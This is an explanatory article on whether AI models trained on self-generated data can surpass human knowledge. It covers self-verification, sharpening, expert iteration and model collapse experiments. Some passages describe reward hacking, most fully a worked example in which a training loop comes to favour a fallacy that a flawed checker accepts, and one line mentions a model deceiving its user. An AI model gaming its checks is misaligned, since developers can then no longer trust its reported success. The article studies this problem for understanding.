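# Can AI systems trained on self-generated data go beyond human knowledge, and does that make them harder to predict?

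## What is self-generated training data, and what would it mean to go beyond human knowledge?

Self-generated training data is material that a machine-learning model, or an earlier version of it, produced and that developers use to train the model further. For example, a Go program can learn from games against itself, and a language model can train on its own solutions to mathematics problems. Most of what language models learn comes from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is finite. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix…* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that models will use up the public stock, about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), between 2026 and 2032.

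Some researchers think self-generated data can do more than replace scarce text, because a model that learns from its own attempts can go beyond what people know. This raises the worry that people will be unable to predict what the model can do or how it will behave. Whether going beyond human knowledge makes a model harder to predict depends on what "self-generated", "beyond" and "predict" mean, and each word has several meanings.

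### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turn text into a probability for each possible next token. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers show the model an enormous body of text and have it predict each next token. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has had no training beyond this stage. It has learned mostly from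 human data, meaning text, images, game records or ratings that people made, and a low loss on such data means that it imitates people well.

In reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining, the model writes an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers look for weights that maximise E[*r*(*y*)], the expected reward *r* for an answer *y* that the model produced. Pretraining uses text from outside the model, whereas in reinforcement learning only the score comes from outside.

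The score may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may be a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check of the answer. The verifier is whatever decides if an output is right, such as a game's rules, a test suite for computer code, a proof checker or another model. Much recent work in mathematics relies on Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Looser verifiers leave room for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score in a way the designers did not intend.

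Many models trained this way write a chain of thought, which is text they produce before answering. Researchers often measure these models' success with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves 30 of 100 problems on the first try and 80 within fifty tries, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@50 is 80%.

Synthetic data is training data made by a program or a model rather than recorded from people or the world. Self-generated data is synthetic data that comes from the model being trained or from its earlier versions. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, so the data is synthetic but not self-generated. In self-play, a model's opponent, partner or problem-setter is a copy of that model or a companion model that learns alongside it. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety when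 developers train models repeatedly on generated data, though definitions vary.

### Who supplies the training signal

Each of these kinds of training needs a starting model, problems to work on, answers to learn from and a way to grade those answers, but people don't have to supply all four.

| Case | Starting model | Problems | Answers | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pretraining | Random weights | Passages people wrote | The next token in the human text | Match with the human text |
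| Distillation | Usually a model with pretraining on human text | People, or a model | The teacher model | Match with the teacher's output |
| Self-generated answers with a checker | A model with pretraining on human text | Mostly people | The model itself | A program, often with answers or tests from people |
| Self-play from a human-trained model | A model with training on human text or games | A copy or companion model | The model itself | Game rules, a code runner or another model |
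| Self-play from random weights | Random weights | Positions from the model's games against itself | The model itself | Game rules, which people wrote |

"Synthetic" is a matter of degree. Even in the bottom row, where AlphaZero belongs, people chose the game and wrote its rules. The top row isn't purely human either. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text whose makers had a language model rate pages for educational value and then trained a filter on the ratings. People wrote the pages, but the model's ratings strongly influenced which ones were kept.

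The word "self" is also used loosely. Yang and colleagues count a process as self-improvement if it runs in repeated rounds without continuous human supervision, even if it uses teacher models, verifiers or other outside parts. A model can meet that definition while learning from a teacher trained on human text. Knowing that a system "improves itself" is therefore little help in judging how much of its knowledge came from people.

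### The case for learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known argument for moving away from human data. David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for founding reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton see two limits on what people can teach a machine. Existing text cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has found yet. And when an expert judges a proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences, the model cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton would replace such judgements with grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the environment, such as an exam result, a resting heart rate or the measured strength of a new material. A person can still provide a grounded reward, for example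 by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted instead of judging the recipe on paper.

By "experience", Silver and Sutton mean data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Under the definitions above, some of this data is synthetic, such as a model's proof attempts graded by Lean, and some is recorded from the world, such as a robot's sensor readings. Silver and Sutton reject using a fixed procedure to make synthetic data, because a model that keeps improving will soon outgrow it.

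The essay's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that generated 100 million formal proofs by working with a proof checker, but only after starting from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. The essay also gives people a continuing role, proposing that a little human feedback could steer a large amount of autonomous learning. It supports its case with examples rather than an experiment. Its claim that imitation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many fields applies to imitation alone, and the leading laboratories no longer train their models that way.

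Silver has since taken a purer position. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is building a "superlearner" meant to discover all knowledge from its own experience "without relying on human data", according to *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence, 2026). Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, add that there will be no pretraining and that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Somebody has to build that world, so humans would supply the environment instead of the answers. Both texts describe aims, not results, and Huang and Lin write for Sequoia, an investment firm that co-led the company's first funding round. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*.

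Sutton has turned against synthetic data. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he was asked whether generating it was a way past the limits of internet data, and answered, "That's just a big mistake." He cites what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Any program that simulates the world, he argues, will therefore be small and wrong in important ways. He said no simulator can supply data on what is going on in other people's minds or on the wear in a particular robot's motors.

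Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, added that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good, and at present people do. Training a drone to fly by echolocation on synthetic data, for instance, would first require experts who understood echolocation well enough to generate the right examples. The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies had successfully trained mainly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had kept comparing the simulator with the road and fixing it, and asked why the agent should not do that itself.

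The objection is narrower than the phrase "a big mistake" suggests. Javed favours learning from simulators as long as the agent builds and corrects them from its own experience, and Sutton grants that the rules are already known in games and in Lean. The Next Web concludes that the objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. It is still relevant to how far success in those fields will carry over to medicine or politics, which have no complete set of rules. That question is open, but developers already train on synthetic data; Microsoft used roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens to train its Phi-4 model.

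### What "beyond human knowledge" can mean

In its weakest sense, going beyond means outperforming the people or models a system learned from, which need not involve any new idea. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents a model that learned more from training data synthesised from a small set of documents than the documents could directly teach it, and attributes this to quantity making up for quality. It leaves open whether that counts as surpassing a creator or only outworking one. Even this weak sense is hard to achieve through distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation needs an existing teacher, and so cannot directly advance the state of the art.

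In a stronger sense, a system goes beyond human knowledge when it discovers a result that no person had but that people can check. Examples include a new proof that the Lean proof checker accepts and a new Go opening that keeps winning. People can learn from these discoveries. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players had improved by learning from the unconventional moves of superhuman programs.

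In the strongest sense, a system goes beyond human knowledge when it uses concepts people cannot grasp, even with help. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts a distinction that the computer scientist Donald Michie drew in 1988. Weak AI performs better as it gets more data, strong AI can also explain what it has learned, and ultrastrong AI can teach it to a person. *Learning to Play* puts AlphaGo, along with most of modern machine learning, in the weak class. But people may still be able to grasp a concept that a system cannot explain, as Go players worked out a good deal from AlphaGo's moves alone. Conversely, a mathematician may be certain that a long proof is correct because Lean accepted it, but have no idea why the theorem is true.

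### What people may try to predict

Predicting a model can also mean several things. One is predicting its abilities, such as whether the next version will be able to find security flaws in software. Another is predicting a single action, such as its next move in a game. A third is predicting the outcome alone, such as who wins the game. A fourth is predicting its dispositions, meaning what it would tend to do in a situation unlike any in its training or testing, for example if it could reach its goal by deceiving its user.

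As a chess engine gets stronger, its moves become harder to predict, but the result of the game becomes easier to predict. A club player cannot reliably predict a top engine's next move, since anyone who always could would play as well as the engine, but the player can predict with near certainty who will win. That prediction depends on knowing the engine's goal. If a model has learned to hack its reward, an observer who knows only the intended goal will get the outcome wrong as well. Chess engines also provide no evidence about dispositions, because they never meet a situation outside chess.

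### From "beyond" to "unpredictable"

The argument that links the two ideas has four premises.

1. Models that learn by imitating people, or from people's ratings, cannot go far beyond what people know.
2. Self-generated data, graded by something other than human opinion, removes that limit.
3. What a model does not learn from people need not resemble what people know or how they think.
4. People find it harder to predict what does not resemble them.

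The conclusion is that the further such training takes a model beyond human knowledge, the less people will be able to predict it.

Silver and Sutton accept the first two premises without qualification. The next six sections cover the evidence on both, from how a model can learn anything from its own output to the mathematics that AI systems have found.

They also hold the third premise, arguing that human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought and that a system that learns from experience may find a better one. But the premise is only that a model need not think in familiar ways. It could still do so because it began from human text or because the problem has few good solutions. The sections on whether people can still read models' reasoning and on what models inherit from other models cover what happens in practice.

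Silver and Sutton claim less than the fourth premise does, writing only that moving away from human data "may" make AI systems "harder to interpret". Interpreting a system means understanding why it acts, which is different from predicting what it will do. Silver and Sutton also expect some safety gains. For example, an agent could notice that its behaviour distresses people and change course, though they concede that this isn't guaranteed. Similarity to people is only one basis for prediction. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they have physical laws and a long record of observations. The sections on forecasting abilities and foreseeing conduct discuss whether developers have anything comparable for self-trained models.

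## How can a model learn something new from data it produced itself?

Training computes a language model's weights from data, and the model computes its output from those weights. So it is hard to see what the model could learn from its own output that it did not already have. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from this puzzle and trace it to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

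### What the inequality rules out

The theorem concerns mutual information. I(*A*; *B*) is the number of bits that learning *A* reveals about *B*, on average. A reliable report of a fair coin toss carries one bit about the toss, and a report that is wrong 11% of the time carries about half a bit. Suppose that some part of the world, *W*, gives rise to data *X*, and that someone computes *Y* from *X* alone, with or without the help of random numbers. Then

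I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*).

Processing an unreliable report cannot yield more information about the toss than the report contained. If *X* is a model's training data and *Y* is its output, the output cannot contain more information about the world than the data did or, by the same reasoning, than the model does. The inequality is too narrow to show that the model has nothing to gain from studying its own output.

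The inequality limits a model to the information in its whole data set, which can be more than the best contributor knew. For example, a hundred independent reports of the same coin toss, each wrong 11% of the time, together establish the result almost with certainty. The inequality also assumes that *Y* depends on *X* alone. That assumption fails if a program tests the model's outputs against something outside *X* and keeps the ones that pass. Each pass-or-fail result can then add at most one bit of information.

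Finally, mutual information counts everything that anyone with unlimited computing power could work out from *X*. The product of two very large prime numbers determines both primes, so by this measure someone who has the product already has its factors, even if no computer could find them. Likewise, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by this measure a beginner who knows the rules has nothing left to learn about good play.

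### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*. Let *P*\* be the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the number of bits needed to spell out the data, given the program's predictions. The length of *P*\* is the **epiplexity** of the data, which is the structure that an observer with this much computing power can extract. The remaining term is the **time-bounded entropy**, which is the part that still looks random to that observer. Researchers can estimate epiplexity roughly by training a neural network on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. A loss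 that falls a long way over a long time means that the network has absorbed a lot of structure.

Computation can increase both quantities. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string of digits. To an observer with unlimited computing power, the string contains no more information than the seed. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers assume, the string has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for a limited observer, so the information that computation has added is only noise.

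Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that update step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces repeating patterns, which the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 produces apparent chaos, and the models made no progress on it. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as the models received more computing power, and epiplexity, the paper's measure of learnable structure, was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same computing power to run, so using computing power to generate synthetic data does not guarantee that the data will contain anything to learn.

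A model with limited computing power may even need to learn more than the program that generated its data contained. A model with enough computing power can predict rule 54 by applying the rule repeatedly, but one without it has to learn which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. In the experiment, epiplexity rose with computing power until the models had enough to simulate the rule step by step, then dropped abruptly.

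Finzi and colleagues take another example, the detective story, from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author can choose the murderer first and then invent clues, but a reader has to reason backwards from the clues to predict the name. To test this, the researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of transition probabilities and showed models only part of the table. The models learned to infer the rest from the sequence, which the generating program never had to do. The order of the data also mattered. Models trained on chess records that gave the final position before the moves had a higher loss but learned more structure than models trained on the usual order. After further training, they were better at evaluating positions, though no better at chess puzzles.

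These cases refute the claim that computation cannot create anything worth learning. But their data came from automata, random tables and human chess games, so they do not show that a model's own writing is worth learning from. Epiplexity also measures how much structure the data contains, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

*Continually self-improving AI* describes a model that learned, from pairs of similar documents in a fixed collection, to write new documents related to the old ones, without help from a stronger model. Training on these new documents worked better than repeating the originals. With 3 billion parameters (weights), the model's question answering improved about 43% as much as it would have with 20 times more unique text. With 6 billion parameters, the figure was 58%. The links between documents were already in the collection, but ordinary pretraining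 had not fully used them.

### Averaging out mistakes

A model can outperform everyone it imitates if their mistakes differ. Suppose three chess players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and one particular blunder the other 60%, and each player's blunder is different. A model that imitates all three equally will give the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. It plays no better than any of the three if it chooses moves at random with those probabilities, but it plays the best move every time if it always chooses the most likely one.

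The sampling temperature controls which of these two behaviours a model shows. At temperature 1 the model follows its learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely option. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that when the experts contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can never beat the best of them. At low temperature the model in effect takes a majority vote of the experts, which can beat the best one.

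Researchers trained three small language models on the written moves of human games from Lichess. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each learned only from players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a level of around 1500. The chess engine Stockfish was used to estimate how much the lower temperature helped. It raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, and the gain came mainly from a few critical positions where it helped much more.

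The 1500 model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In line with this, they found less variety in the moves of the 1500 data, though they could measure variety only in positions that came up often. Variety matters because if the three players above all favoured the same blunder, it would have a probability of 60%, and the low-temperature model would play it every time.

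Developers could train a new model on these low-temperature games so that it plays better by default. But this should work only once, because the new games no longer contain the disagreements that made the vote useful. Zhang and colleagues also write that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not. The chess models went beyond their sources only in the weakest sense, by outperforming them.

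### Checking an answer instead of producing one

It takes seconds to check a completed sudoku and much longer to fill one in. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after the model has filtered or reweighted them by its own checks, minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 30% of a model's answers are right, and 45% of the answers it approves are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. In symbols, if *J* is accuracy and ε is the amount by which the retrained model falls short of the approved answers, then

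*J*(new model) − *J*(old model) ≥ gap − ε.

The method needs answers that vary, checks that go with correctness, and training that reproduces the approved answers faithfully.

Song and colleagues had base models from several families answer each question 128 times and judge every answer. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from their own checks. With suitable checking methods, the gain from self-checking, measured as a share of the room left for improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 8.8% of four-by-four sudoku puzzles, and filtering its own answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. The smaller versions gained nothing, because checking a sudoku takes some skill, despite its reputation for being easy.

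When Song and colleagues repeated the process, the gains ran out. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model, and part of the improvement in the first round was only better formatting of answers. The models became more likely than before to find a correct answer within a few attempts, but less likely to find one when given many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones instead.

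Huang and colleagues explain such gains as *sharpening*, in which self-training creates no knowledge but makes "hidden knowledge" easier to reach. A model that writes one token at a time can miss the complete answer it gives the highest probability. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.6 but no continuation with a probability above 0.3, while another has a probability of 0.4 and a continuation with a probability of 0.9. The best answer starting with the first word then has a probability of at most 0.18, compared with 0.36 for the second, so always choosing the more likely word leads to the less likely answer. Finding the most likely complete answer is intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

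For nearly every question, a sharpened model puts nearly all its probability on the answer that the original model scores highest. One way to sharpen a model is to sample *N* answers to each question, keep the highest-scoring one and train on the selected answers. Huang and colleagues did this with *N* = 50, using the probability of the whole answer as the score. Compared with always taking the most likely next token, this raised the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-Mini model by about 19% in relative terms on a set of competition mathematics problems. On easier school problems the rise was under 2%. In other tests, choosing answers by probability sometimes made results worse, either because the original model was too weak for its scores to be informative or because the method favoured short answers with too little reasoning.

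The theory also gives a cost. For methods that only sample answers and score them, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

*C* = E[1/π(*y*\*|*x*)],

where π(*y*\*|*x*) is the probability that the original model gives to its own best answer *y*\* to a question *x*. If that answer turns up once in a thousand attempts, the method needs on the order of a thousand attempts per question. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this cost in theory, for models with a suitable mathematical structure. In either case, sharpening only helps if the answers the model scores highest tend to be correct. Whether reinforcement learning does more than sharpen real language models is a matter for experiment, covered in a later section.

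### Searching, then learning from the search

Sampling complete answers fails when a correct answer needs many unlikely steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds about once in ten billion tries. If each step can be checked before the next one is tried, a search needs about ten tries per step, or about a hundred in all.

*Expert iteration* turns this advantage into training data. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the method and applied it to the board game Hex. It works as a loop:

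1. A neural network, the apprentice, suggests promising moves in a position.
2. A search program, the expert, uses those suggestions to explore possible continuations and settles on a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. Training adjusts the network to imitate the choices that the search made.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which can now look at better continuations in the same time.

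The search and the network make up for each other's weaknesses. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search plans well from one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, whereas a network can generalise across positions. AlphaZero used the same kind of loop, and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models.

This loop can continue beyond two or three rounds because each new network gives the search a better starting point. It can keep going as long as the search finds better moves than the network's first guess. In a board game, the rules supply the information the network lacked, and the search works out their consequences.

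### A checker that is wrong 1% of the time

A weak model can improve quickly even with an imperfect checker. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer but wrongly accepts 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The checker accepts the 100 right answers and 99 of the wrong ones, so about 50% of the accepted answers are right.

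Suppose that training on the accepted answers produces a model that is right on new problems as often as those answers were. Of its next 10,000 answers, about 5,025 are right and 4,975 are wrong. The checker accepts all the right ones and about 50 of the wrong ones, so 99% of the accepted answers are right. In general, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by *a*/*b*, where the checker accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. Here the ratio is 100. If the model never produces a right answer, the odds are zero and remain zero after every round.

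The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. Suppose instead that 1% of the wrong answers contain a particular fallacy, and that the checker always accepts these and rejects all other wrong answers. In the first round, it still accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. But every wrong answer from the retrained model contains the fallacy, so the checker accepts them all, and accuracy stays at 50% however many rounds follow.

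If the checker also rejects 10% of right answers, perhaps because some correct proofs are too long for it to process, accuracy starts to fall after the first round.

| Share of answers that are right | Random mistakes | One fallacy always accepted | Same fallacy, and 10% of right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After 1 round | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| After 2 rounds | 99% | 50% | 45% |
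| After 10 rounds | Nearly 100% | 50% | 26% |

By the tenth round in the last column, the checker accepts 97% of the model's answers. Anyone who watched only the acceptance rate would think that training was going well. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention on the model's part because the loop favours whatever the checker passes most often. Testing the checker on a random sample of the original model's answers would not reveal the problem either, because the checker accepts only 1% of the wrong ones. Developers would have to test the checker again on the answers that survive each round, using an independent way to tell which are right.

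### Where the checker's knowledge comes from

In this example the model already produced right answers, and the checker distinguished them from the wrong ones. A proof checker such as Lean can do this without observing the world, because a proof's validity depends only on the rules of logic. A model that checks its own work can use knowledge that it has but does not reliably apply. Neither kind of checking can establish who won an election held after the model's training data ended. In such cases the inequality applies in full, because no amount of computing can recover a fact that the data does not determine.

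The evidence on facts that do appear in the data is mixed. Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one percentage point on trivia questions, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. They found a gap only when a model had seen a fact an intermediate number of times. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. They could do neither after too little exposure, though most could do both after enough.

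Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 got about half the scores right when asked for the results of basketball games from around 2013. When shown possible scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. A model like this might recover some half-learned facts by checking its own guesses, though Davidson and colleagues did not try training on the results. Telling the models to reason for longer made no meaningful difference to their recall or their overall accuracy in checking.

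Facts that change create a blind spot like the fallacy in the example. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, because nothing in the new data marked it as false. A model that checked its own data would therefore let outdated facts through in every round. To remove them, the checker needs a current source, such as an up-to-date record, a measurement or a person who has looked.

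## When does training on generated data make models worse?

When developers train on a model's unchecked output, they also train on its mistakes. The damage from one round may be too small to notice, but over many rounds it can build up into model collapse. A simple example using a bell curve shows how this happens.

### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

Suppose real data follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and variance σ², where variance measures how widely the values spread. The first round of training draws *n* values from the real data and fits a bell curve to them. Each later round draws *n* values from the previous round's curve and fits another curve to those, so no real data enters after the first round.

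The standard method, maximum likelihood, takes the average of the samples, *x̄*, as the new mean and their average squared distance from *x̄* as the new variance. But *x̄* sits in the middle of these particular samples, so they lie a little closer to it than to the true mean:

Σ(*xᵢ* − μ)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² + *n*(*x̄* − μ)².

The left side is *n*σ² on average and the last term is σ², which leaves (*n* − 1)σ² for the term in the middle. Dividing by *n* gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/*n*)σ². Every round takes away the same fraction, so after *t* rounds the expected variance is

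(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ σ².

With 100 samples per round, 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. The mean also wanders, because sampling errors carry over from each round to the next. Eventually the model produces only one value, which is on average as far from the true mean as a random draw from the real data.

Statisticians usually correct the shrinkage by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still goes to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If factors of 1.5 and 0.5 are equally likely, their average is 1, but one of each leaves only 0.75 of the starting value. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, but grows enough in a few to keep the average at σ².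 With 100 samples per round, a typical run has about 0.6% of its original variance left after 500 rounds.

Rare categories disappear in a similar way. A category with a probability of 0.1% is missing from a set of 1,000 samples about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model fitted to such a set gives the category a probability of zero, so it never comes back. After ten rounds, there is about an 84% chance that the category has disappeared. Common categories last much longer. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurs λ times in the original data survives *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*), so a word that occurs 100 times has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time when the data set is large and the fit is close to ideal.

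In the examples above, the only source of error is the finite number of samples. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues that made model collapse widely known, describes this source and two others that affect real models. One is the limited range of shapes a model can represent. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts much of its probability in the gap between them. The other is imperfect training, which may stop early or settle on a poor solution. All three can add to the errors that a model passes on.

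### Experiments on text and images

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further after pretraining) on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

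In another set of runs, each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. News coverage of the paper mostly left out this result, but it matters more to developers, who have no reason to discard their human-written text.

Alemohammad and colleagues had run similar experiments on images in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). In one, they trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 128-by-128-pixel photographs of faces. They compared training later generations of models on generated images alone, with a fixed set of real photographs, and with new real photographs each time. They concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline in quality or variety, and that preventing it takes enough new real data in every generation.

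Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, interpret the same face experiment differently. On their reading, when generated images accumulated alongside the fixed photographs, the error rose and then leveled off at a fairly low value, which would mean the decline was limited and not merely delayed.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In most of the early experiments, each generation's output replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that the web does not work like this, because new pages join the old ones. They compared the two arrangements in linear regression, where the model fits *d* coefficients to *T* noisy data points per round and the noise has variance σ². The error of the first model, trained only on real data, is

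*E* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).

If new data replace old, each round adds the same squared error, *E*, so the total after *n* rounds is *n* times *E*. If all data accumulate, the points from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set when they arrive. Their noise therefore moves the fitted coefficients by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total is then *E* times the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

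| Data for each new model | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, same amount each round | 10 *E* | 100 *E* | No limit |
| Latest model's output, amount growing in step with the rounds | 2.9 *E* | 5.2 *E* | No limit, but very slow growth |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.55 *E* | 1.63 *E* | 1.64 *E* |

The middle row shows that having more data explains only part of the benefit. Keeping the original data also means that every later model trains on some real data.

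In the language-model experiments, accumulating data again worked better than replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and sampled a new collection of equal size from each model. With replacement, the loss of a model with 9 million parameters rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth round and 2.91 by the tenth, an increase in perplexity from about 6 to 18. With accumulation, its loss fell slightly, to 1.74 in the fourth round. The loss of a model with 126 million parameters went from 1.71 to 2.23 with replacement and to 1.59 with accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tested whether models could stay close to their starting data, which was simpler and more uniform than human writing.

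Lowering the sampling temperature made replacement much worse. When the 9-million-parameter model wrote its stories at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1, replacement drove the loss to 5.82 by the fourth round, while with accumulation it stayed at 1.75. Low temperature helped the chess models of the previous section by removing individual players' blunders, but when the output becomes the next model's training data, it also removes unusual but valid sentences.

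Accumulating data protected some kinds of models less than others. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a simple image generator lost variety more slowly when generated images were added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. But its error still rose, and glasses and accessories became rarer in its pictures.

Accumulation also takes more compute each round, because the training set keeps growing. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) avoided this by keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. In five settings, including pretraining language models on TinyStories, the error was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. They also solved the bell-curve case for full accumulation. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance settles at about 98% of the original.

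### What counts as collapse

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that findings conflict on whether small amounts of synthetic data do harm. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues studied a regression problem and found that even when only one training example in a thousand was synthetic, enlarging the training set eventually stopped improving the model.

A simple average shows how so little synthetic data can have that effect. Suppose that 99.9% of the values come from a real source with a variance of 1, and 0.1% come from a synthetic source whose mean is wrong by 1. The average stays off by about 0.001 however many values there are, so its expected squared error cannot fall below one millionth. With real data alone, the expected squared error is 1/*n*, which reaches one millionth at a million values and keeps falling. With fewer than a few thousand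 values, the difference is too small to notice. The contamination becomes the main source of error only beyond about a million values.

This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who ask whether the error grows without limit from round to round. In the example above, it stops shrinking but doesn't grow. Accumulation looks worse by a stricter standard. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) compares a model's error with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data, and counts it as collapse if the ratio grows without limit. After 100 rounds of accumulation in the regression example, the training set is 100 times larger and the error is 1.63 *E*. With 100 times as much real data, the error would be around 0.01 *E*. The accumulated data did no harm after the first few rounds, but it was almost useless as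 a substitute for new real data.

In a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the literature and counted eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argued that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that developers can easily avoid. Schaeffer also co-wrote both studies that found accumulation to be safe, so the review's assessment of them is not neutral. Even so, "collapse" can mean an error that grows for ever, the loss of rare cases, a narrowing to a few outputs or slower improvement from more data, and a remedy for one of these may do little for another.

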